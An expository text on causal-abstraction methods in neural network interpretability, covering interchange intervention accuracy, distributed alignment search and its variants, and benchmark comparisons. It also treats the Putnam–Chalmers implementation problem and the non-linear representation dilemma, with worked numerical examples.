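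With 16 inputs there are 16 × 16 = 256 base–source pairs for B₁, and 16³ = 4,096 combinations if B₁ and B₂ take their values from separate sources. If each of the four objects can be one of three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs for one variable and 531,441 combinations for two. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of the combinations.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a variable Z placed in a set of units S, and n possible inputs,

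IIA = (1/n²) Σ [N(b; S from s) = A(b; Z from s)], summing over all bases b and sources s.

Here N(b; S from s) is the network's output on b when the units in S take their activations from s, and A(b; Z from s) is the algorithm's output after the matching change. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same as its base, nothing changes, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

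The next table gives the IIA for several placements in the equality network.

| Variable | Units swapped | Agreements out of 256 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | H₁, H₂ | 256 | 1.00 |
| B₁ | H₁ only | 176 | 0.69 |
| B₁ | H₃, H₄ | 128 | 0.50 |
| First comparison of the rewired circuit | H₁, H₂ | 128 | 0.50 |
| Both comparisons of the rewired circuit | H₁ to H₄ | 256 | 1.00 |

A swap with no effect would score 0.50 for B₁, because the base and the source have the same value of B₁ in half of the pairs. The rewired circuit scores no higher than this when we change one comparison. But it scores 1.00 if we swap all four units from a single source, because swapping the entire state tests only the outputs.

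Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and co-workers at Redwood Research published in 2022, uses similar swaps, but here the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. It replaces activations with those from a random input on which the algorithm's variable has the same value. For the base 0, 0, 0, 1, the activations of H₁ and H₂ could come from any input whose first two values are equal, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, and the output should still be False. Such swaps would also succeed if we had placed B₁ in units that don't affect the output. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with those from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that this tests either a whole explanation or the effect of selected components, depending on the score.

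### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021 that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when corresponding interchange interventions on the two have matching effects. But researchers still had to find the units that correspond to each variable by trying one group after another, and a layer of 768 units has more than 10²³¹ possible groups. Even a complete search can fail if the network spreads several variables over the same units. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations and swaps coordinates of the rotated vector between runs.

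The small network that stores its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees shows why this helps. It outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we match x₂ to the unit h₂. The base input (1, 0) gives activations (0.94, −0.34), and the source input (1, 1) gives (1.28, 0.60). In the algorithm, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the output to 1. But replacing the base's h₂ with the source's gives (0.94, 0.60), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs 0.

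DAS performs the swap in rotated coordinates:

1. Rotate both activation vectors. Undoing the 20-degree rotation gives (1, 0) for the base and (1, 1) for the source.
2. Replace the second coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate back, which gives (1.28, 0.60).
4. Run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88, so the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts.

In symbols, the new activation vector is

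h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b),

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. The matrix R has one column for each swapped dimension, and its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Here it has the single column (0.34, 0.94).

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network, so DAS learns it from examples. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs swaps, and measures the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

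Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. With 16 units per layer, it found both comparisons in the first hidden layer with an IIA of 1.00. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons at the end never scored above 0.55, although it also solves the task perfectly. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training.

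Their second test used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. If a man is in a taxi, he is in a car, but if he is not in a taxi, he may still be in a car. An algorithm can solve this with two variables: whether the first word implies the second, and whether the sentences contain "not", which reverses the answer. In layer 9 of BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned on this task, DAS found both variables with an IIA of 1.00.

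However, a second rotation split the subspace for "the first word implies the second" into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT apparently stores the two words there rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test could not distinguish the two possibilities. The same check on the equality network scored about 0.50, which suggests that it represents whether two objects match.

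### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires someone to choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. In principle, an activation vector with 1,024 numbers calls for a separate run for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoided this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate k a weight between 0 and 1,

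M(k) = σ((k − b₁)/β) σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. The coordinate then takes a fraction M(k) of its value from the source and the rest from the base. As training proceeds, β shrinks and the boundaries become sharper. A coordinate two places inside one boundary and far from the other has a weight of 0.88 when β is 1, and almost exactly 1 when β is 0.1.

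They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price and two bounds, and asked for "yes" if the price lay between them and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. The researchers compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
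| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, as a single variable | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the boundary checks have much stronger support. Dropping the second variable from "left and right boundary" gives "left boundary", so the first two algorithms are compatible. "Left boundary" is a weaker hypothesis and easier to satisfy, so its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

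A rotation of Alpaca's activations has 16.8 million parameters, so it could fit the training examples without finding anything general. To check this, Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 and $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.95, about the same as before. It was 0.83 both when they added unrelated text to the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The locations with the highest IIA also formed a clear pattern, with the boundary checks appearing around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token.

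The highest IIA was still 0.71 on a thousand questions that Alpaca answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca may use the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly miss the right answer.

### Calendar arithmetic in Llama

Interchange interventions can also distinguish between algorithms that have the same outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model might count around a circle of twelve months and arrive directly at February. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The first algorithm seemed a natural guess because the model's activations for the months lie roughly on a circle.

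In this study, the researchers trained only the columns of R that they needed, usually eight for months. Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so eight columns contain about 33,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in all of R. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could change either the starting month or the number of months to add, with an IIA above 95%. Just after the feed-forward part, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The results for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition were similar.

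Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two quantities, but both algorithms allow for that. To tell the algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. When they moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they did so about as often as Llama answers ordinary questions correctly. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made Llama answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher.

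The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when swapped into an addition problem. An algorithm that counts around a circle would already have merged them. The circle reappeared at the last token, but only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. When Llama answered questions about months wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swap gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

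The swaps between tasks failed much more often than the swaps within a task. The swaps show that a shared sum has a large effect on the answer, but other computations may also contribute.

### Comparing ways of finding variables

Studies like these use different tasks and scores, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which provides common tasks, models and source inputs, along with a private test set. One part of the benchmark ranks methods for finding an algorithm's variables in a language model.

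In one task, the model picks the right colour from four labelled options. The benchmark's algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. Suppose the base has the labels A to D, the source has the labels W to Z, and the source's second option is correct. If we replace the base's position variable with the source's, the model should answer B, the second label in the base. If we replace the label variable instead, it should answer X. A method therefore has to find the two variables separately.

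DAS did best in the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method, did no better than individual neurons. They learn without labels to rewrite activations as a large set of features, most of them inactive at any time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported that submissions using non-linear methods substantially improved the results for this part of the benchmark, but such flexible maps raise a separate problem.

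DAS is slow if it has to search every layer. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, find promising places first. They record how swapping each of the algorithm's variables changes the output over many pairs of inputs, and do the same for each candidate place in the network. They then use optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Kantorovich distance, to match variables to places so that the total difference between their effects is as small as possible. The resulting match can be used directly to specify swaps in the network, or to narrow the search for DAS.

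Several methods were tested on the benchmark's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

| Method | IIA for position | IIA for label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting neurons | 0.79 | 0.66 | 14 |
| Selecting features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.80 | 15 |
| Selecting principal components | 0.77 | 0.94 | 15 |
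| Optimal transport with principal components, in two stages | 0.76 | 0.96 | 68 |
| Optimal transport, then DAS | 0.88 | 0.87 | 25 |
| DAS in every layer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 510 |

DAS had the highest average, but selecting principal components gave a better result for the label. A rotation can isolate any set of principal components, so DAS probably missed a better subspace. A low score can therefore result from a failed search even when the network represents the variable.

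The results for the equality task support the same conclusion. On a network with three layers of 16 units, Chang and colleagues reached an IIA of 0.993 in about four seconds by adjusting individual neurons, while DAS reached 0.997 in about three minutes. The earlier figure of 0.60 for groups of units may therefore be low partly because the search tried only neighbouring units, although the new method also adjusts how far each neuron's activation moves.

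### What a score of 0.85 leaves undecided

Whether 0.85 is a good score depends first on the baseline, which is the score of a swap that has no effect. For B₁ in the equality network, the baseline is 0.50. In the network that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, it is 0.75, because changing one input often doesn't change the output. A score of 0.85 is 70% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score in the first case, but only 40% in the second. Even mistakenly placing x₂ in the unit h₂ scores 0.94, because only one of the 16 pairs reveals the error.

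Chang and colleagues separate pairs in which the swap should change the variable from pairs in which it should not. If the two kinds are equally common, an overall IIA of 0.85 might mean that the algorithm is right on 85% of each kind, or that it is right on every pair in which the swap should change nothing and on only 70% of the others.

Alpaca also answered 85% of the price questions correctly, so an algorithm that is always right was unlikely to score 1.00, though one that also predicted the network's mistakes could in principle do so. Scores can still exceed the network's accuracy, as they did for the boundary checks, because a swap sometimes puts the network in a state from which it answers correctly.

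An algorithm could also score 0.85 by being right on 70% of pairs and no better than a coin toss on the rest. To find such patterns, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, link two inputs if the algorithm correctly predicts the results of swaps between them in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

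In one test, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, was fine-tuned to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three parts is true half the time. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looked for the final answer at one location in layer 7 and reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The groups of inputs differed in whether "o₁ and o₂" was true, which suggested that this location held only o₃.

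A short calculation supports this. Suppose the place holds exactly o₃. If o₃ is true in the source, which happens half the time, both the model and the algorithm answer "true" after the swap. If o₃ is false, they agree only when "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in the base and the source, which has probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81, close to the measured score. So a place that holds only part of the answer can look like a fairly good match for the whole answer. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "o₁ and o₂" to recover the full algorithm and rule out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", an algorithm with the same outputs.

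In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements about who filled which container with what, then answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps between two inputs succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The algorithm worked well for questions about the first three statements or the last one, but badly for those in between. On new inputs from the group where it worked well, its IIA was about 0.90.

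High accuracy within a group can still be weak evidence that a subspace controls an attribute. Li and colleagues also used MDAS, a version of DAS that searches for a subspace that changes one attribute and leaves others alone. They wanted to change the language Llama associates with a city without changing, for example, its continent. The overall IIA was only 0.14, but it was about 0.98 among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should change nothing, so even a subspace that had no effect on the language would pass that test.

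### How many swaps are enough

When researchers test only a sample of swaps, the measured IIA can differ from the true value by chance. If they fix the number of swaps n in advance and choose them at random, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence this is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.85 means that the true value is probably between 0.81 and 0.89. If they test 100 places and report the best one, the margin has to cover all 100 and grows to 0.064.

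This guarantee does not hold if researchers keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee gives bounds that hold however often they check. The simplest version sets a stricter standard at each successive check, which widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to 0.095. In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the IIA. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 when betting against it. Researchers can therefore reject any value against which the gambler multiplies the stake by 20.

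The betting method can need far fewer swaps than the simple bound. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer and matched the original after about 99% of swaps. Establishing a score of at least 0.90 for this version took 1,141 swaps with the simple bound and 64 with the betting method.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps they expect to fail. Suppose that 10% of pairs are of a suspicious kind and fail half the time, while the rest never fail, so the true IIA is 0.95. A researcher who draws half of the tests from the suspicious kind will see 25% of all tests fail. Giving each suspicious test a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 corrects for this and brings the estimated failure rate back to 5%. Asiaee's bounds also cover this kind of sampling, even if the researcher adjusts the proportions in response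 to earlier results.

These guarantees all hold only for a particular choice of swaps. In the experiment with digits, each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of taking its activation from the source. When Asiaee raised this chance to 50%, the same simplified network's score fell from 0.99 to 0.69. The two scores are for different swap rates, so more samples would not settle which one matters.

These bounds also don't rule out an alignment that works by accident. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was many times larger than the input, because DAS had more random structure to search through.

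Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on an untrained model with the same architecture as Alpaca. The highest IIA was 0.69, barely above the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer. They also found a subspace that switched the output to "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". When they changed the prompts or the random weights, the IIA dropped to zero. They expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental matches.

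## Whether any network can be mapped to any algorithm

The high scores of some untrained networks raise an old problem in philosophy. If we can freely choose how an object's states correspond to a computer program's states, we can make almost any object fit almost any program.

### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. For example, an automaton without inputs might alternate between two states, A and B. On this argument, a rock implements that automaton between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering the rock, so it is never in the same physical state twice. We can therefore label all its physical states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and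 all those in the other three minutes B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

Putnam's labels satisfy the commuting condition for the states the rock actually passed through. Chalmers objects that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered physical states with no label. If the automaton has a rule that D follows C, something in the rock must also guarantee that transition, even if the automaton never reaches C on this run.

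On its own, this requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers describes a system with a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock states, in order, with the states the automaton goes through from its starting state. If that leaves out some of the automaton's states, we repeat the labelling from one of them with the dial at 2, and so on. Each label is then followed by the automaton's next state, whatever state the system starts in.

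For an automaton with inputs, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock, because the starting state and the inputs determine the state of any deterministic automaton. Suppose a machine always outputs 0. If we add a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way, even though nothing in the machine tests for primes.

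Chalmers's solution is to require that the parts match as well. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the next value of each component depends on the current components and the inputs. A system that implements one must have a separate physical region for each component and make the transition the automaton specifies from every combination of values. Chalmers points out that without separate regions the components would add no constraint, because we could define each one by labelling states of the whole system. Constructive abstraction has a similar requirement for its groups of low-level variables.

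The definition still allows one kind of false implementation. If each region stores a record of the previous contents of all the regions, we can again choose labels to suit any automaton. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No realistic system could keep this up, but Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude such systems, and he leaves finding one as an open problem.

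### A theorem about neural networks

In a mathematical model of a neural network, the records do not have to grow, because a single real number can encode any amount of information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions, if we can re-describe each layer's activations with any alignment map we like. The conditions are:

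1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a list, even an endless one.
2. Every layer is injective, so different inputs always produce different activations there.
3. Every layer is surjective onto the outputs. For each possible answer, some activation vector in that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The order of computation can match. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, with earlier variables in earlier layers and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
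5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map gives an IIA of exactly 1.

We can see how the proof works in the small network that stores its two inputs in rotated form and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Now consider an odd algorithm for the same task. It first computes a variable D, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. It then outputs 1 if D is 0 and x₁ is 1. No unit in the network computes D, but we can build an alignment map that makes the algorithm fit:

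1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Re-describe the activations that input k produces as the pair (k, k). The first number will stand for D, and the second is the spare.
2. A swap of D from source s into base b now gives the pair (s, b). If s and b are different, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for.
3. Choose activations that no other pair uses and that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

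For example, if the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the swap changes D from 1 to 0. Since x₁ is still 1, the algorithm outputs 1. The swapped pair is (1, 3), which we let stand for the activations h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. These add to 3, so the network outputs 1 too. The table gives the answer the algorithm requires for each swap.

| Source | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
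| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the diagonal, the source equals the base, so the network already gives the right answer. Of the other 12 swaps, three need a pair of activations that adds up to more than 1.8, and nine need a pair that adds up to less. Infinitely many pairs meet each condition, so IIA is 1.00. But the map is a lookup table that contains all the algorithm's answers, and the network only converts a pair of activations into a 0 or a 1, so a different algorithm would need only a different table.

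The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The spare neuron in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many swaps, so enough unused activation vectors always remain. As in Chalmers's leftover case, every part stores everything, and the match with the algorithm comes from how the stored states are labelled.

### How realistic the conditions are

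Text and digital images are countable, because they consist of tokens or pixels with finitely many possible values. Inputs that can be any real number are not countable, although computers round them to finitely many values.

Rounding causes a different problem, because the proof uses single numbers that each identify the whole input. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. On a real computer, we would have to spread the information identifying each input over several numbers, and a layer has a limited number of them.

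Injectivity can fail when units replace negative numbers with zero, which is why the circuit that compares A₁ with A₃ doesn't fit the hand-built equality network under any alignment map. Transformers are less likely to lose information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer's layers are injective with probability 1 when its initial weights are random. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) describes a later theorem that covers almost all settings of the weights, under some smoothness assumptions, and needs only the last token's activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) points out that individual components such as layer normalisation can still merge vectors, but these results concern only the vectors that prompts produce.

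Injective layers give different inputs different activation vectors, but the differences may be tiny. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on the equality task and found that no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced identical activation vectors. But in the third layer, the closest vectors for inputs with different correct answers were about 0.09 apart, and the closest for inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart. An alignment map would need to magnify such differences to use them.

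The condition on outputs is easy to meet when there are only two answers. A language model with a large vocabulary might have tokens it can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rarely a problem in practice. The condition on the order of computation limits what "any algorithm" can include, since an algorithm with ten sequential steps won't fit into three layers.

The proof needs the last condition, that the network solves the task, only for interventions that change nothing, such as those on the diagonal of the table. If the small network gave wrong answers on its ordinary inputs, we could still fill in the other 12 entries correctly. So even a network that cannot do the task can score almost perfectly on swaps between different inputs.

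### Finding such maps in practice

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment in three ways. They swapped individual neurons without a map, used a linear map as in distributed alignment search (DAS), and used a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated non-linear maps that are still invertible.

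Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that makes both comparisons fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps it was close to 100% in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network made the comparisons. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

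For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Since the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists, the researchers checked whether theirs could at least fit the training data. It reached over 99% on its training data with 1,000 swaps, but stayed below 55% with 1,280,000. The map could memorise only the smaller set, probably because it had to separate activation vectors that were almost identical.

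A second task, deciding whether "P and Q, or Q and R" is true, provided a clearer test because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. P, Q and R each state that two objects match. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, and the other computes Q and "P or R". The researchers trained one network to implement each algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps, the right algorithm had an IIA of about 1 in both networks, while the wrong one had about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored about 1 in both networks.

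The researchers also studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After an introduction that mentions Juana and Kristi, the models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then picks the other name.

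Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes almost perfectly. The fully trained small models scored lower than the untrained ones. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start.

These tests used new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the data used to train the maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that weren't in that data, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. An untrained model represents each name by random numbers, so what a map learns about one name is unlikely to help with another. Training seems to have given the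 model a way to track who gives and who receives that doesn't depend on the particular names.

### A re-description that changes the parts

Less complicated maps can also cause problems. Geiger and colleagues show this with the circuit that compares A₁ with A₂ but never uses the result, D₁. The circuit computes the final answer, D₂, in one step, and the output C copies it. In the re-description, B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. On every input, B₁, B₂ and C have the same values as in the original circuit.

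The difference appears when we intervene. These are the values for the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0:

| Intervention | D₁ | D₂ | C | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set D₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting D₁ to 0 doesn't affect the output, because nothing in the circuit uses D₁, but it does change B₂, whose definition includes D₁. To set B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, as the original circuit requires, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also give D₂ a new rule, "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ". Changing one variable in the high-level model therefore requires changing the main calculation in the actual circuit.

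*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an even smaller example. Two bits, X₁ and X₂, are re-encoded as Y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and Y₂, which equals X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying Y₂ into Y₁ instead of assigning a fixed value. Recovering X₁ takes both new variables, so X₁ and X₂ no longer correspond to separate groups of variables. Every matched intervention still has the same effects in both descriptions.

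Zaghw and colleagues prove that, if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, we can re-describe the values within each group and reorder the variables without breaking any constructive abstraction, as long as we keep track of where each group goes. Any other re-description breaks at least one constructive abstraction, although it may leave others intact. This rule assumes we know the groups, but in a trained network researchers usually have to mix neurons to find them.

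### Linear maps only

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations that DAS learns. This excludes the odd algorithm in the four-input example. The base (1, 0) should give 1 after we swap in D from the source (0, 0). But the source's activations are both zero, so swapping any rotated coordinate sets it to zero, which cannot lengthen the base's activation vector. That vector has length 1, and for any vector of length 1 or less, h₁ + h₂ is at most about 1.41. The network outputs 1 only when this sum is above 1.8, so no rotation gives the required output.

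This reply assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. If a network doesn't, a linear search may miss an algorithm it uses. Geiger and colleagues report that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a non-linear code, in which the size of a vector encodes a symbol's position. They knew of no pretrained language model in which a non-linear representation had been shown to play a causal role. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network in their logic task may have changed to a non-linear code during training. In the later layers, linear maps fitted one of the algorithms better early in training than at the end, while non-linear maps continued to fit it well.

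We could restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, which prevents them from amplifying weak signals. However, *Parasite Features* finds spurious alignments even with linear maps.

### A price for complexity

A second reply is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful probe can memorise the right answers, so high accuracy may be weak evidence of what the network encodes. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise, others plotted accuracy against complexity, and others counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never settled.

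For alignment maps, the trade-off between complexity and fit gives information that a single score does not. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map fit throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. A lookup table like the one for four inputs also grows quickly. With 1,000 inputs, it needs 999,000 invented entries, while the size of a rotation of the same layer does not depend on the number of inputs.

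But this approach needs an agreed measure of complexity and a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies extra complexity. The rotation of Alpaca's activations has more parameters than many small non-linear maps, so counting parameters would make it the more complex map. The approach also assumes that the variables a network uses are simple to describe in terms of its activations. Chalmers suggested a uniform mechanism behind each transition instead of a long list of special cases. This faces the same difficulty, because he could not say exactly what counts as uniform.

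### New inputs

The third reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. This test separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one when the names were new. It requires us to decide which inputs belong to the same task, but not whether the network's encoding is linear. New sentences with familiar names were too easy a test, and even a model that really uses the algorithm might fail on names in another alphabet.

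This requirement also can't contradict the theorem, because whatever test inputs we choose, a perfect map exists for the training and test inputs together. The test measures whether a learning procedure can find that map from the training inputs alone, so the result depends on the procedure as well as on the network. A failure might mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, or only that the procedure overfitted.

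Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if an invertible map, however strange, gives us full control of the network in terms of the algorithm. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, after learning to tell "up" from "down". A lookup table for the original pictures would have no entries for arrows, so it would give us no reason to expect this.

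## False positives and rival algorithms under linear maps

A linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations so that swapping values along the combination produces the answers an algorithm predicts, even though the map cannot act as a lookup table. Several algorithms can also fit the same network. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore mislead even when we allow only rotations, or no re-description at all.

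### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The direction of h₁ is disconnected, meaning that h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The direction of h₂ is dormant, meaning that h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

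Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. An algorithm that stores x and then outputs it should output 5 after a swap. Swapping in the source value of h₃ gives 5, while swapping in the source values of h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1. We can also rotate the plane of h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees, so that its coordinates are proportional to the sum h₁ + h₂ and the difference h₁ − h₂. The base has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, and the source has a sum of 5. If we swap only the sum, the new activations must add up to 5 and differ by 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and the dormant unit h₂ becomes active, with a value of 2.

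| Swapped into the base | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The same happens for every base and source, so the sum has an IIA of 1, just like h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the feed-forward units of layer 8 don't contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in those units that controls the order of the names, and another in the residual stream just after them.

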